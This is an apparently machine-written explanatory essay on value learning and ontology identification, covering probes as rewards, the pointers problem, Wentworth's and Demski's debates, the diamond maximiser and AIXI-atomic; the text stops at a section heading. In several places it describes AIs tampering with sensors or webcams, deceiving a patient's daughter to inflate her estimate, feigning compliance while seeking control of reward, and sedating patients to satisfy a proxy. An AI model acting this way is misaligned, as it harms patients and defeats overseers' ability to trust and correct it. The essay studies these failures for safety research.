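# Value learning that relies on an AI's own concepts, and how it fails when they do not match human ones

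## Defining a goal in terms of an AI's own concepts

Value learning is AI safety research that tries to get an AI to pursue the goals people actually have. Nobody knows how to write most of those goals in code, so many researchers have proposed using the AI's own concepts instead. A capable AI must build some picture of the world to act in it, and that picture may already include a concept of what people care about. Engineers could then find that concept and make it the AI's goal. This works only if the AI's concept covers the same cases as the human one, and it can fail to do so in several ways.

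Suppose an AI looks after hospital patients, and its goal is for each patient to be well. The AI never observes wellness directly. It receives heart rates, blood pressures, laboratory results, camera images and nurses' notes, and predicts how these will change if it gives or withholds a drug. The part of the AI that makes these predictions is its *world model*. A *latent variable* is a quantity in the model that never appears in the data, so the AI has to infer it. Examples are how far an infection has spread, another person's happiness, and even temperature, since a thermometer shows only the height of a column of liquid. A *concept* is a latent variable or category that an agent uses to sort situations and predict them, and an agent's *ontology* is the set of all concepts in its world model. A doctor's ontology includes infection, pain and recovery. The AI's may include only some of these,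 or may sort what happens on the ward into categories no doctor would recognise.

A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world according to how good it is. *Reward* is the number that a training process gives a system for an action or outcome. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) distinguish a utility function, which refers to elements of the agent's own world model, from reward, which is one of the things the agent perceives. This description of reward fits language model training only loosely, because that training uses reward to adjust the network's weights, and the network need never see it. Reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, relies on the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising a reward signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan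 (2024) call this idea the reward hypothesis and count it among the dogmas of their field.

### The two-step recipe

The shortcut has two steps. First find the concept C in the AI's world model that corresponds to what people care about. Then make utility or reward a function of it, U(s) = f(C(s)), where s is a state of the world as the model represents it. An early and explicit version comes from Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, whose agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model:

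u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all z

In this formula, h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, q is the model it has learned, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states. Suppose a week of readings leaves the AI 70% confident that the patient is recovering and 30% confident that an infection is spreading unseen. If recovery has a utility of 1 and infection has a utility of 0, the utility of h is 0.7.

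The oldest way to carry out the recipe is to write a rule by hand. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The designer writes it before the AI has learned anything, so "John Smith" and "healthy" are only specifications (text, images, recordings) that some procedure must later match to structures in the learned model. Until then, the agent uses a temporary utility function that drives it to learn. Hibbard assumes that the matching procedure exists but does not describe it. He allows that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

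The second way to define a goal is with labelled examples. Trained recognisers can spot cats in videos even though nobody can write a rule for doing so. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers the same approach for outcomes: people label some good and some bad, and the labels change how the AI rates the rest. The difficulty is that the AI has to work out what each label refers to. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher showing an AI a strawberry. The AI receives pixels, but the teacher means to label the object that caused them. Arbital's *Value identification problem*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, makes the same point with webcam images of healthy patients. An AI shown a thousand such images would have to work out that "well" describes the people in the beds.

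A third approach works directly with the network's internals. Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a concept from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs), and use the probe's output as reward, or they change the activations directly to steer behaviour. Wentworth proposes a more ambitious version in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He would locate the AI's internal concept for the intended goal, locate the process it uses to search for plans, and rewire that process to aim at the concept. He thinks the first step would be more like writing out the goal in the AI's internal language than finding one ready-made concept. He also doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

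Something more modest already works. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to detect hallucinations, meaning false claims that the model presents as fact. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores were the reward. The finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model itself making fewer errors, 35 from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from corrections that resolved the errors they addressed. Most of the gain therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model. The probes were also trained to reproduce the judgments of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this approach has the same problems as labelled examples.

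### The trouble with rewarding sensor readings

Rewarding the patient AI whenever the bedside monitor shows normal values would be far simpler, but the AI could then earn its reward by interfering with the monitor. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the observed reward as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward the environment issues and d is the effect of whatever the agent has done to its sensor. If the agent has fixed the sensor to report 1, it observes a reward of 1 whatever ř is.

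Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that a reinforcement learner would choose to use a "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations. In Hibbard's account of the argument, P is the agent's probability that such a box exists, and the box always gives a reward of 1. Seeking the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), where r < 1 is the average reward for acting without using the box. With r = 0.8, seeking the box is worth more once P exceeds 5/6, and exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard notes that this falls short of a complete proof.

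Hibbard's own toy example gives the agent the opposite incentive. Three on/off variables follow a fixed rule that fails 1% of the time. The agent sees two of them, earns utility for matching the third, which it cannot see, and can overwrite both of its observations. It leaves them alone, because without accurate observations it would guess worse and its expected utility would gradually fall towards 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. An AI that treats a patient, and whose utility depends on the patient, has a similar reason to keep the monitor connected, since without readings it cannot tell which drug to give. But Hibbard argues from toy examples, and in a perfectly predictable world this reason disappears once the agent's model is accurate.

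Nor does it help to define a goal over the model if the model's variables follow the sensors. Taylor and colleagues work through the case of an AI that should put a sandwich in a room. They pick a state G in which there certainly is a sandwich, compress each state S into a short description φ(S), and set

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

so that states resembling G score well. Suppose φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations. A real sandwich (state A) then comes apart from a photograph in front of the camera with a rock on the scale (state B), because moving the camera would expose the photograph. In state C the AI has plugged its own inputs into a virtual world that imitates a room with a sandwich, whatever the AI does next. The predictions in C match those in A, so φ may be identical for both. Taylor and colleagues suggest restricting φ to features that change slowly, so that C stays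 close to the moment just before the AI entered the virtual world. They call this worth exploring and leave it unformalised.

### How the worry arose

The dispute began with an earlier proposal. In 2001, as Soares recounts, Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then having a more intelligent system produce as much recognised happiness as it could. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether this system would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky cared more for dramatic effect than for truth and had confused reinforcement learning in general with one kind of neural network. According to Soares, Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

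The general form of the problem dates from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which observes that an agent's goal may refer to entities in its ontology and may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that ontology. Soares took this up as *ontology identification*, the problem of linking a goal to a world model without knowing in advance how that model represents things. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) met the same obstacle in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which looks for a way to train a predictive model to report what it knows. Ontology identification is the counterexample that defeats a series of training strategies there. In cognitive science, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines need shared concepts before anyone can try to give them shared values.

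### What the recipe takes for granted

The recipe works only if the AI has a concept that covers what people mean by "the patient is well" and engineers can find it. The concept must also keep covering the same cases when the AI optimises for it and as the AI learns more. What people mean by "well" is itself a latent variable in their heads, which raises the pointers problem, the question of what such a variable refers to in the world.

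An AI may lack the human concept that its goal refers to, such as wellness. An AI trained only to forecast vital signs might use variables for fluid balance, drug clearance and bacterial load. Wellness also includes whether the patient is frightened and whether she can walk, and the AI may not need to represent either to make its forecasts. Rane and colleagues give a human parallel. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall glass and a short one still think the tall glass has more, because they lack the adult concept of volume. An adult and a child will then struggle to agree on a fair share of juice, even if both want to be fair. The standard example for machines is the diamond maximiser, an imagined AI whose goal refers to carbon atoms but which later adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic.

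The AI may instead have a different concept that overlaps with the right one, such as "the monitor readings are normal". The two usually agree, but they differ when a monitor lead falls off a healthy patient, or when a drug keeps a dying patient's blood pressure up. Image classifiers have made this kind of mistake. Rane and colleagues cite one that had associated the word "wolf" with the snow behind the wolves. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about a classifier in his laboratory that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. It was using the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day the slide was made. Training can favour such a proxy over the intended concept whenever both fit the data.

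In other cases, everything that makes up the concept is in the model, but no single variable holds it. In the milder version, the concept is stored across several neurons. *The Story So Far*, a popular account of interpretability research, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 fire together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread", so inspecting one neuron at a time finds none of the three. Probes can often cope with that, since they read many neurons at once. The problem is worse if the patient AI keeps pain in one part of its model, mobility in another and fear in a third, and never combines them because no prediction requires it. Engineers who attach utility to the pieces they happen to find will leave out the rest. They may know what wellness is but not how the model represents it, a problem that Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls "unknown representation".

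The fourth failure can survive every test that the designers think of. Suppose the AI's concept amounts to "stable, calm and free of pain", and that it agreed with the doctors' judgement on nearly every case in the hospital's records. The AI now compares plans (the scores are invented):

| Plan | Score by the human concept | Score by the AI's concept |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the infection and get the patient walking | 0.90 | 0.80 |
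| Give painkillers and wait | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Keep the patient in deep sedation for good, on a ventilator | 0.05 | 0.99 |

If the AI considers only the first two plans, it picks the right one. A more capable AI that searches more widely also finds the third plan, which is the worst, and picks it. The records did not reveal this problem because no doctor had ever kept a patient in that state as treatment. In a passage quoted by Soares and by Taylor and colleagues, Stuart Russell makes the general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about those other variables.

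A rule against sedation would help little. Soares points out that such a patch blocks one route to the objective but leaves the objective unchanged, so the search moves to the nearest route still open. Narrowing the concept can make it too restrictive. Taylor and colleagues consider an AI that learns "screwdriver" from 10,000 examples. If its concept is as simple as possible, it may make absurdly tiny screwdrivers, but if the concept is as narrow as possible, it will accept only the 10,000 it has seen.

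### Representing a concept and caring about it

The patient AI can represent wellness without caring about it. It represents wellness if some variable in its model tracks how the patient is doing. It cares about wellness, in the sense the recipe needs, if it chooses actions for their effect on that variable. An AI could correctly answer any question about the patient's condition while its utility function depended on the monitor. Soares compares this to how people understand that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction, yet do not conclude that contraception is wrong.

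In the Gemma experiment, probes could detect from the model's activations that a claim was probably false, yet the model had written the claim anyway. A successful probe establishes only that the information is present. As Prasad and colleagues explain, showing that a model uses a variable requires an intervention, in which researchers change the variable and check whether behaviour changes with it.

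The smiley-face dispute had already mixed the two questions. Yudkowsky asked, among other things, whether a network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. That question is about representation, and a language model's ability to explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person is evidence against that part of his worry. But this ability is little evidence of which of the two a machine would produce if its reward depended on a recogniser that accepted both.

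Engineers who find the right concept inside an AI still need a way to make the AI pursue it. Wentworth's proposal requires the AI to have an internal search process that accepts a new target, and some commenters on his post doubted that trained systems will have one. They expected many shortcuts specific to the training tasks, with most of the planning effort spent on choosing which plans to consider. If a patient-care AI worked this way, engineers could switch its target from "readings normal" to "patient well" and still have a system whose habits all serve to keep the readings normal.

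## Why human values refer to things in human models of the world

Suppose a patient's daughter wants him to be comfortable. Neither she nor the AI can observe his comfort. She infers it from his face and from what he tells her on video calls, so "comfortable" is a latent variable in her world model. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that most of what people value is also latent in their world models. To act on the daughter's values, an AI therefore has to work out what her variables refer to, either in the world or in its own model.

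### Acting on an estimate

Wentworth uses an idealised agent as a stand-in for the person. Its world model is a network of variables X, with arrows running from causes to effects. A few of the variables are things the agent does or observes. Most are latent, such as trees, cars and other people. Its utility u(X) depends mainly on the latent ones. Since it cannot look up their values, it chooses the action a that maximises

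E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here E is the average over the agent's beliefs, and "do" means that the agent itself sets A to a. Better reasoning would not remove the uncertainty, because even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

In the formula, u(X) is how good things are by the person's standards, and E[u(X)] is the person's estimate of that. The daughter can act only on her estimate, but she wants u(X) itself to be high.

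An AI can raise the daughter's estimate of her father's comfort without making him more comfortable. Suppose (with invented numbers) that if the AI changes his medication, he will be comfortable with probability 0.8, and she will estimate 0.8. If it coaches him to smile on calls, he will be comfortable with probability 0.3, but she won't know about the coaching and will estimate 0.95. An AI that maximises her estimate will coach him. If she knew about the coaching, her estimate would fall to 0.3 and the AI would have no reason to do it.

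People also care about things they will never find out. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth gives the example of paying to have your name etched on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, you have lost what you paid for and will never know.

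Some commenters doubted that people want anything beyond good estimates. They argued that we prefer a friend to be happy rather than faking it only because we would eventually discover the pretence, which would spoil a later estimate. That may explain the friend example but not the plaque, because nobody will ever discover that the plaque is missing.

A person can even value things she never thinks about. Suppose u is a sum of terms f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃. She can then compare her options by f(X₃) alone. So she can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about the stranger, as long as her decisions don't affect it.

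### Ghosts

The latent variables in a person's world model feel to that person like real things in the world, which is why Wentworth calls them pointers. The *pointers problem* is to identify which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another agent's model correspond to them. "Tree" looks like an easy case. Trees recur all over the Earth, and examining one helps to predict others, so an alien with a very different world model would probably notice them too. Later work on natural latents tries to make this precise, but *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes that work for mostly using examples such as gases, dogs and teacups, and very rarely friendship or loyalty.

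At the other extreme is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied with only believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, what should an AI do for her?

Her utility function takes a state of her own model as its input, and that state includes a value for how happy the ghosts are. Nothing in the physical world corresponds to that value. Saying that her values are "actually satisfied" is therefore what programmers call a type error, giving a function the wrong kind of input. People can try to fix this problem for the father's comfort by agreeing on which conditions of his body and mind count as comfortable, but ghosts don't exist, so they have no conditions to agree on.

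Several commenters saw no problem, because ghosts that do not exist cannot be unhappy. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) accepts this for the simple version of the case and gives a harder one. Suppose you are honest, work hard and don't murder your relatives because you want to please the ghosts of your ancestors. An AI might still be able to handle this if your beliefs already determine how you would change your mind on learning that the ghosts do not exist. So suppose also that learning this would leave you lost, and that you would not trust whatever you came to value afterwards.

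Demski describes three ways you might react. You might drop the explanations that involve ghosts and keep your other values as they were. You might give up every value you had justified by ghosts, which would leave physical pleasure, beauty and some kinds of dancing. Or you might go through your values one by one and try to work out which you would have held anyway. An AI might correctly predict how you would react, but you would not accept that prediction as an account of your values. You would want help thinking it through first.

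One commenter replied that few people's values depend on a single variable in this way. A woman who explains her love for her family in terms of ghosts would probably keep protecting them without the ghosts. That seems right, but Demski has a more ordinary example. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, while many psychologists believe that the symptoms reinforce one another without a hidden cause. With five symptoms, a model can either link every symptom to every other or add a sixth variable that explains all the correlations. The sixth variable may make the model simpler and faster to run, which is a good reason to use it whether or not it exists. But people who use it also come to care about it, and want the depression gone. An AI that models only the five symptoms has no variable for that wish to refer to.

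### Asking people and watching them

An AI could try to learn people's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In Wentworth's example, one world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. They give low rankings to other worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people object to mass graves in the news rather than to the killings, and choose a world where the killings go unreported.

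The AI could instead describe what it might do and ask people to rank the actions. They would be judging E[u(X) | do(X_AI = x)], where X_AI is the AI's action, and they would have to use their own model to estimate it because u has no meaning outside that model. They would need the time and brainpower to trace the consequences, and a model accurate enough to get them right. Their model would also have to be able to represent the action. A premodern thinker might not have been able to make sense of a proposal for genetic engineering, let alone rank it. Accuracy is hard to achieve because the model has to be right about latent variables, which nobody can check directly and some of which may refer to nothing. The usual test of a model only measures how well it predicts observations.

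Watching what people do has a limit that a short calculation brings out. Write o for what the daughter observes, a for what she does and L for the latent variables. Then define

v(o, a) = Σ P(L | o, a) · u(o, a, L), summed over L

The function v averages the latent variables out of her utility function u, using her beliefs. An agent that shares her beliefs and maximises v makes exactly the choices she makes by maximising u. As long as those beliefs stay fixed, nobody can tell from her choices whether she wants her father to be comfortable or wants to see the things that would convince her he is.

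Her behaviour also reveals nothing about how much she values people her choices don't affect. One commenter suggested looking at small efforts, such as whom she votes for and which charities she supports. But an AI could infer how much she values people from these efforts only if it already knew which beings she cares about, and "beings she cares about" is another latent variable in her model.

### Whose model should the AI use?

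If the AI reasons with the daughter's world model, every input to her utility function has a value, but the AI predicts no better than she does. Its own model predicts well but may lack some of those inputs. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, an earlier post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, sets out the options. Let Ω_H be the set of possible world histories in the human's ontology, and let U_H give each history a score between 0 and 1.

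The AI could look for plans that score well on U_H according to the human's own predictions. Such an AI would still be useful, since it could solve logic puzzles whose solutions people can check but not find. But if a plan used nanotechnology, and the human's model predicted that nanotechnology does very little, the plan would look harmless whatever its actual effects.

To use its own predictions, the AI needs a translation φ. This takes a history ω in the AI's ontology and returns a probability distribution over the human histories that best represent it. The AI then maximises

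U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

All the difficulty is now in the translation φ. The AI searches across the whole range of histories, so φ has to be right about nearly all of them, and translating even one terrible history as a good one may be enough to cause disaster. φ also has to capture things like a loss of human autonomy, which may not correspond to anything the AI finds useful for prediction. The post is pessimistic about getting such a translation.

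Another option is to treat the person's values as if they were about the AI's ontology. The post notes that value-learning algorithms of the time did this by default, since they did not distinguish the two ontologies. But people act on their own concepts. Someone who gets a calculation wrong because she has never heard of quantum physics would appear to such an AI to want the wrong answer. The AI could treat her answer as a mistake, but a good account of her mistakes would have to describe her ontology.

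Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes a related problem with the AI's model of the person. In the models it considers, a person's circumstances (x) shape what she wants (z), which shapes what she does (y). A program fits the model to predict y from x, then reads off z. This works if some version of the model matches reality and there is enough data (and some technical conditions hold). If no version matches, the model can predict choices well even when z is not what the person wants. Suppose shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data leave out the temperature. The fitted preferences may then depend on something that merely happened to vary with the temperature, or may be weaker than the real ones. More data will not fix this, just as more points will not make a straight line fit a curve.

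Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental. Designers can try to improve the AI's model, but the inputs to human values are in people's heads, and designers cannot choose what is there. Steinhardt suggests requiring good predictions in many situations that could have arisen but did not. The model would then have to be right about any preference that would affect a choice in one of those situations. That could cover strangers, since the daughter could help them in some possible situations. But nobody observes these situations, and Steinhardt says it is unclear how to train a model on them.

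Demski answers, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that the AI should take on the person's prior as well as her utility function. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, including how she would respond to it. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and she does not trust that belief, she has no reason to trust its plans, even if it has exactly her utility function. If she does trust the AI's methods, an AI that starts from her prior will trust them too, so nothing is lost by starting there. Demski means the prior people would endorse on reflection, since their actual beliefs are often poor.

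Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post, gives a formal version of this. The person has a fixed basic ontology with states S₀ and a reward r defined on them. Every hypothesis about the world, however detailed, comes with a map ι from its own states to S₀, so a state s has reward r(ι(s)). These maps let someone value latent variables while still learning what the world is like. The AI can do better than the person because it has other sensors and a programmable computer. But the formalism depends heavily on S₀. If every state in S₀ contains ghosts, something has to count as a ghost under every hypothesis.

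Demski's own post applies the same thinking to depression. People need to believe, by their own standards, that the AI's estimate of depression tracks the truth. The AI should not set out to convince them that depression is cured, fall back on their cruder model, or simply use the best available translation, which may still be a bad one. Its estimate need not match theirs, and an AI that aimed for a match could get one by fooling them. People can trust the AI's estimate above their own, much as they might trust a psychiatrist whose new theory had won a Nobel Prize and led to better treatments. This would let an AI use better concepts than ours, but only if people are good at judging when it deserves their trust.

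### Neighbouring problems and objections

People discussing the pointers problem often have different problems in mind. Demski separates five:

- People cannot evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to optimise their evaluations, and it is hard to say what a better evaluation by the same people would be.
- Nobody can write out human values in full, so designers need a short specification that leads an AI to learn them.
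- Behaviour fits many different sets of values. Stuart Armstrong showed that favouring simple explanations does not help, and can even produce a utility function with its sign reversed.
- The AI may not share the ontology in which people's values are expressed. This is Wentworth's main subject.
- An AI that is still unsure what people value may do well by changing their values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

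Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, an AI that translated the daughter's values perfectly could still have a reason to persuade her to want less.

One commenter objected that Wentworth had conflated finding a concept with getting an agent to care about it, and proposed calling the second task the motivation problem. An alien might learn our concept of happiness and still not care whether humans are happy. An advanced AI would very likely understand what people mean by their words, so an English sentence might be enough to find the right concept.

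Wentworth replied that if an AI has the right concept, people can make a pointer to it, but they still have to do so. They must know which of the AI's variables is the right one, or find a training signal that refers only to that variable. Suppose an AI is trained to maximise how often someone presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what she wants and still give her a design with side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button. The commenter answered that what counts as a pointer would then depend on the creature. One alien might obey any sentence it understood, while another might need labelled examples or brain surgery. Wentworth held that people would still have to specify the right thing completely in each case.

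They did not settle the matter. Another commenter doubted that an AI would even understand the words as people do, since its concept of a fusion generator might leave out safety features that people take for granted.

A different objection is that people may have no definite values to point to. *The AI is the model* argues that people have no single true utility function, and that they have desires only when described at a suitable level of abstraction. "Charlie wants to go to the gym" is not a fact about atoms, and no single level of description is the correct one. Wentworth accepts that people may be unable to rank some pairs of outcomes, but says the rankings they do have still depend on latent variables. He compares a person to a robot with a utility function written into its code. An engineer could ascribe various goals to the robot's circuits, but "the utility function I hard-coded"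 still refers to one definite thing. Nobody wrote a person's values, though, and if several descriptions of what she wants fit her equally well, an AI needs some further reason to serve one of them.

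## When the AI's model contains nothing that matches the goal

If an AI's world model has no variable for human values, the cause could be that human values are vague. The *diamond maximiser* thought experiment rules out this explanation by giving an imagined AI a single, precise goal, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky's 2015 Arbital page *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

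In the easiest version of the problem, the AI also has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer that nothing in its surroundings can damage, and faces no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky still considered this version unsolved, and thought the main remaining difficulty was linking the goal to the AI's world model.

Arbital's entry on ontology identification splits that difficulty into two parts. *Unknown substrate* means the designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something unknown. *Unknown representation* means the designers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the AI's model. Better physics would help with the first problem and better tools for reading the AI's model would help with the second, but neither would solve the other.

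### AIXI and its unreadable hypotheses

The standard example of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that take in actions and put out observations and rewards. Whenever new data arrive, AIXI discards every program whose output does not match them. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then follows the plan p that maximises

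Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), summed over all programs q that fit the history so far

Here V(p, q) is the total future reward from following plan p if q is the environment. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none gets more reward on average over all computable environments weighted in this way. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter also describes a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computing time is of order t · 2^l, and when l is 300 bits, 2^l is already larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

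To turn AIXI into a diamond maximiser, V(p, q) would have to be the amount of diamond that plan p produces in environment q. But q can be any program. The designers know which of its output bits stand for the webcam image, but they don't know what its intermediate calculations represent. One program might track every atom in the room, while another might contain no objects, only rules for how one webcam image follows another.

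Arbital's most extreme example is a program that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation that evolves there, and motivates the civilisation to predict the webcam's bits. A utility function would have to decode that universe, locate the civilisation and extract its thoughts. Even then, it could measure the diamond in AIXI's surroundings only if the civilisation had already worked out how much there was. If these programs make the same predictions, more data will never distinguish them, and AIXI weights them only by length.

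*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to other goals, but not to diamonds. It replaces the reward with any continuous utility function over histories of actions and observations. "Continuous" means that a long enough stretch of the history fixes the utility as closely as you like. If a real diamond and a perfect fake lead to the same history, the function must give them the same score. A designer could try to score each history by how much diamond it makes likely, but she would again need to find diamond inside the hypotheses to calculate that.

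### Rewarding pictures of diamonds

Another option, rewarding AIXI when its webcam shows diamonds, fails for the same reason as rewarding the hospital AI for normal monitor readings. According to Arbital, AIXI would probably build a machine to take over the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers two repairs. People could penalise the agent whenever they catch it tampering, but a capable agent would then behave as they wanted while it looked for a way to take permanent control of the reward. They could also install sensors that are hard to fool. The agent will then make real diamonds only if that is the easiest way to get the right readings, and designers are poor judges of what is easiest. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit.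 The search found a circuit that worked as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

### AIXI-atomic

Designers who cannot read arbitrary programs could allow only hypotheses that they can read. In an example from Arbital, programmers know the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei. They build *AIXI-atomic*, in which every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms in a fixed format. A carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches a simulated webcam into a prediction of the real webcam's data. The programmers also patch the simulated physics to fit everything they have observed so far.

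AIXI-atomic then sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. It discards the simple atomic universes because they predict the wrong results. It cannot switch to nuclear physics, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. But a computer built from atoms in a classical universe can simulate quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis left is therefore an enormous atomic computer that simulates a quantum world and controls what the webcam shows.

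According to this hypothesis, a diamond on the laboratory bench is only data in the computer's memory. The bench holds no type-6 objects, so making more diamonds there gains nothing. AIXI-atomic instead picks whatever action it expects to produce the most diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital does not describe the resulting behaviour, but AIXI-atomic would have no reason to fill our universe with diamond.

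A person who learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms had contained six protons all along. The programmers gave AIXI-atomic no procedure for redefining its goal like this.

### Zero probability and indifference

Suppose the programmers fix AIXI-atomic's beliefs by adding quantum universes to its hypotheses, but leave the utility function alone. In a quantum universe the function finds no type-6 objects and always returns the same number, c. Let ε be the probability that the universe is made of classical atoms. The expected utility of a plan p is then

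EU(p) = ε · E[U | p, atomic] + (1 − ε) · c

The AI cannot change which kind of universe it is in, so the second term is the same for every plan. As long as ε is above zero, the AI picks the plan with the highest E[U | p, atomic]. The original AIXI-atomic, which gives quantum universes zero probability, picks the same plan.

For example, suppose ε is one in a million and c is 0. Plan A would turn a mountain of coal into diamond if the universe is quantum, but would make no diamond if it is atomic. Plan B would make one extra diamond if the universe is atomic and do nothing otherwise. The AI with corrected beliefs assigns plan A an expected utility of 0 and plan B an expected utility of one millionth of a diamond, so it chooses B. The original AIXI-atomic values B at one full diamond and also chooses it. In Arbital's phrase, such an agent "cares about only fundamental carbon".

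Correcting the AI's beliefs therefore does not repair its goal. Even with an accurate understanding of physics, the AI would still act only for the sake of a kind of universe that it considers almost impossible.

### What changes when computing power is limited

AIXI is a poor guide to real systems in one respect, because it has unlimited computing power. It has no reason to represent a diamond as a single object if a shorter program makes the same predictions by tracking every atom. A real learner doesn't have the computing power to do that, so it has to find shortcuts.

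Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested this idea on a row of on/off cells. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Applied many times, the rule produces moving patterns called gliders, which collide in regular ways. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the row many steps later. Some models had to give the final row directly, while others could work out the intermediate rows first. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much structure each model had learned by how much information it would take to describe the trained model.

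At first the direct models did better, and they learned more structure as their computing power grew. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the amount of structure learned fell sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and no longer needed gliders. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect that, with natural data, more computing power will usually lead a model to learn more structure. So a real learner, unlike AIXI, has a reason to form a concept of diamond, since treating a diamond as one hard, stable thing takes much less computation than tracking its atoms. But this applies only to concepts that reduce the computation needed for prediction, and how many human concepts do so is an empirical question.

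A model may not learn a concept even when it would be useful. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted orbits even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of points labelled with the gravitational force on the planet. This should have been easy if the model had been using Newton's concept of force, but its force predictions were poor. A formula fitted to them gave a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one slice of the data to another. Kepler had likewise predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses, before Newton explained them by a force.

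Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. These models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, rather than the position on the board. Different positions can allow the same moves, so a goal that referred to the position could go wrong if engineers attached it to such a model.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to simple design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code at the start of training. Gravity depends on distance, but the model had to learn which bins were close together and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their model fitted ellipses as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions,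 it developed a representation of force.

Engineers can thus influence which concepts a model forms. But Liu and colleagues could check whether the model had learned Newton's law because they already knew the law, and nobody has an equation for wellness to check a hospital AI against. These models were also trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model can be trained on physics textbooks.

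### Models at several levels

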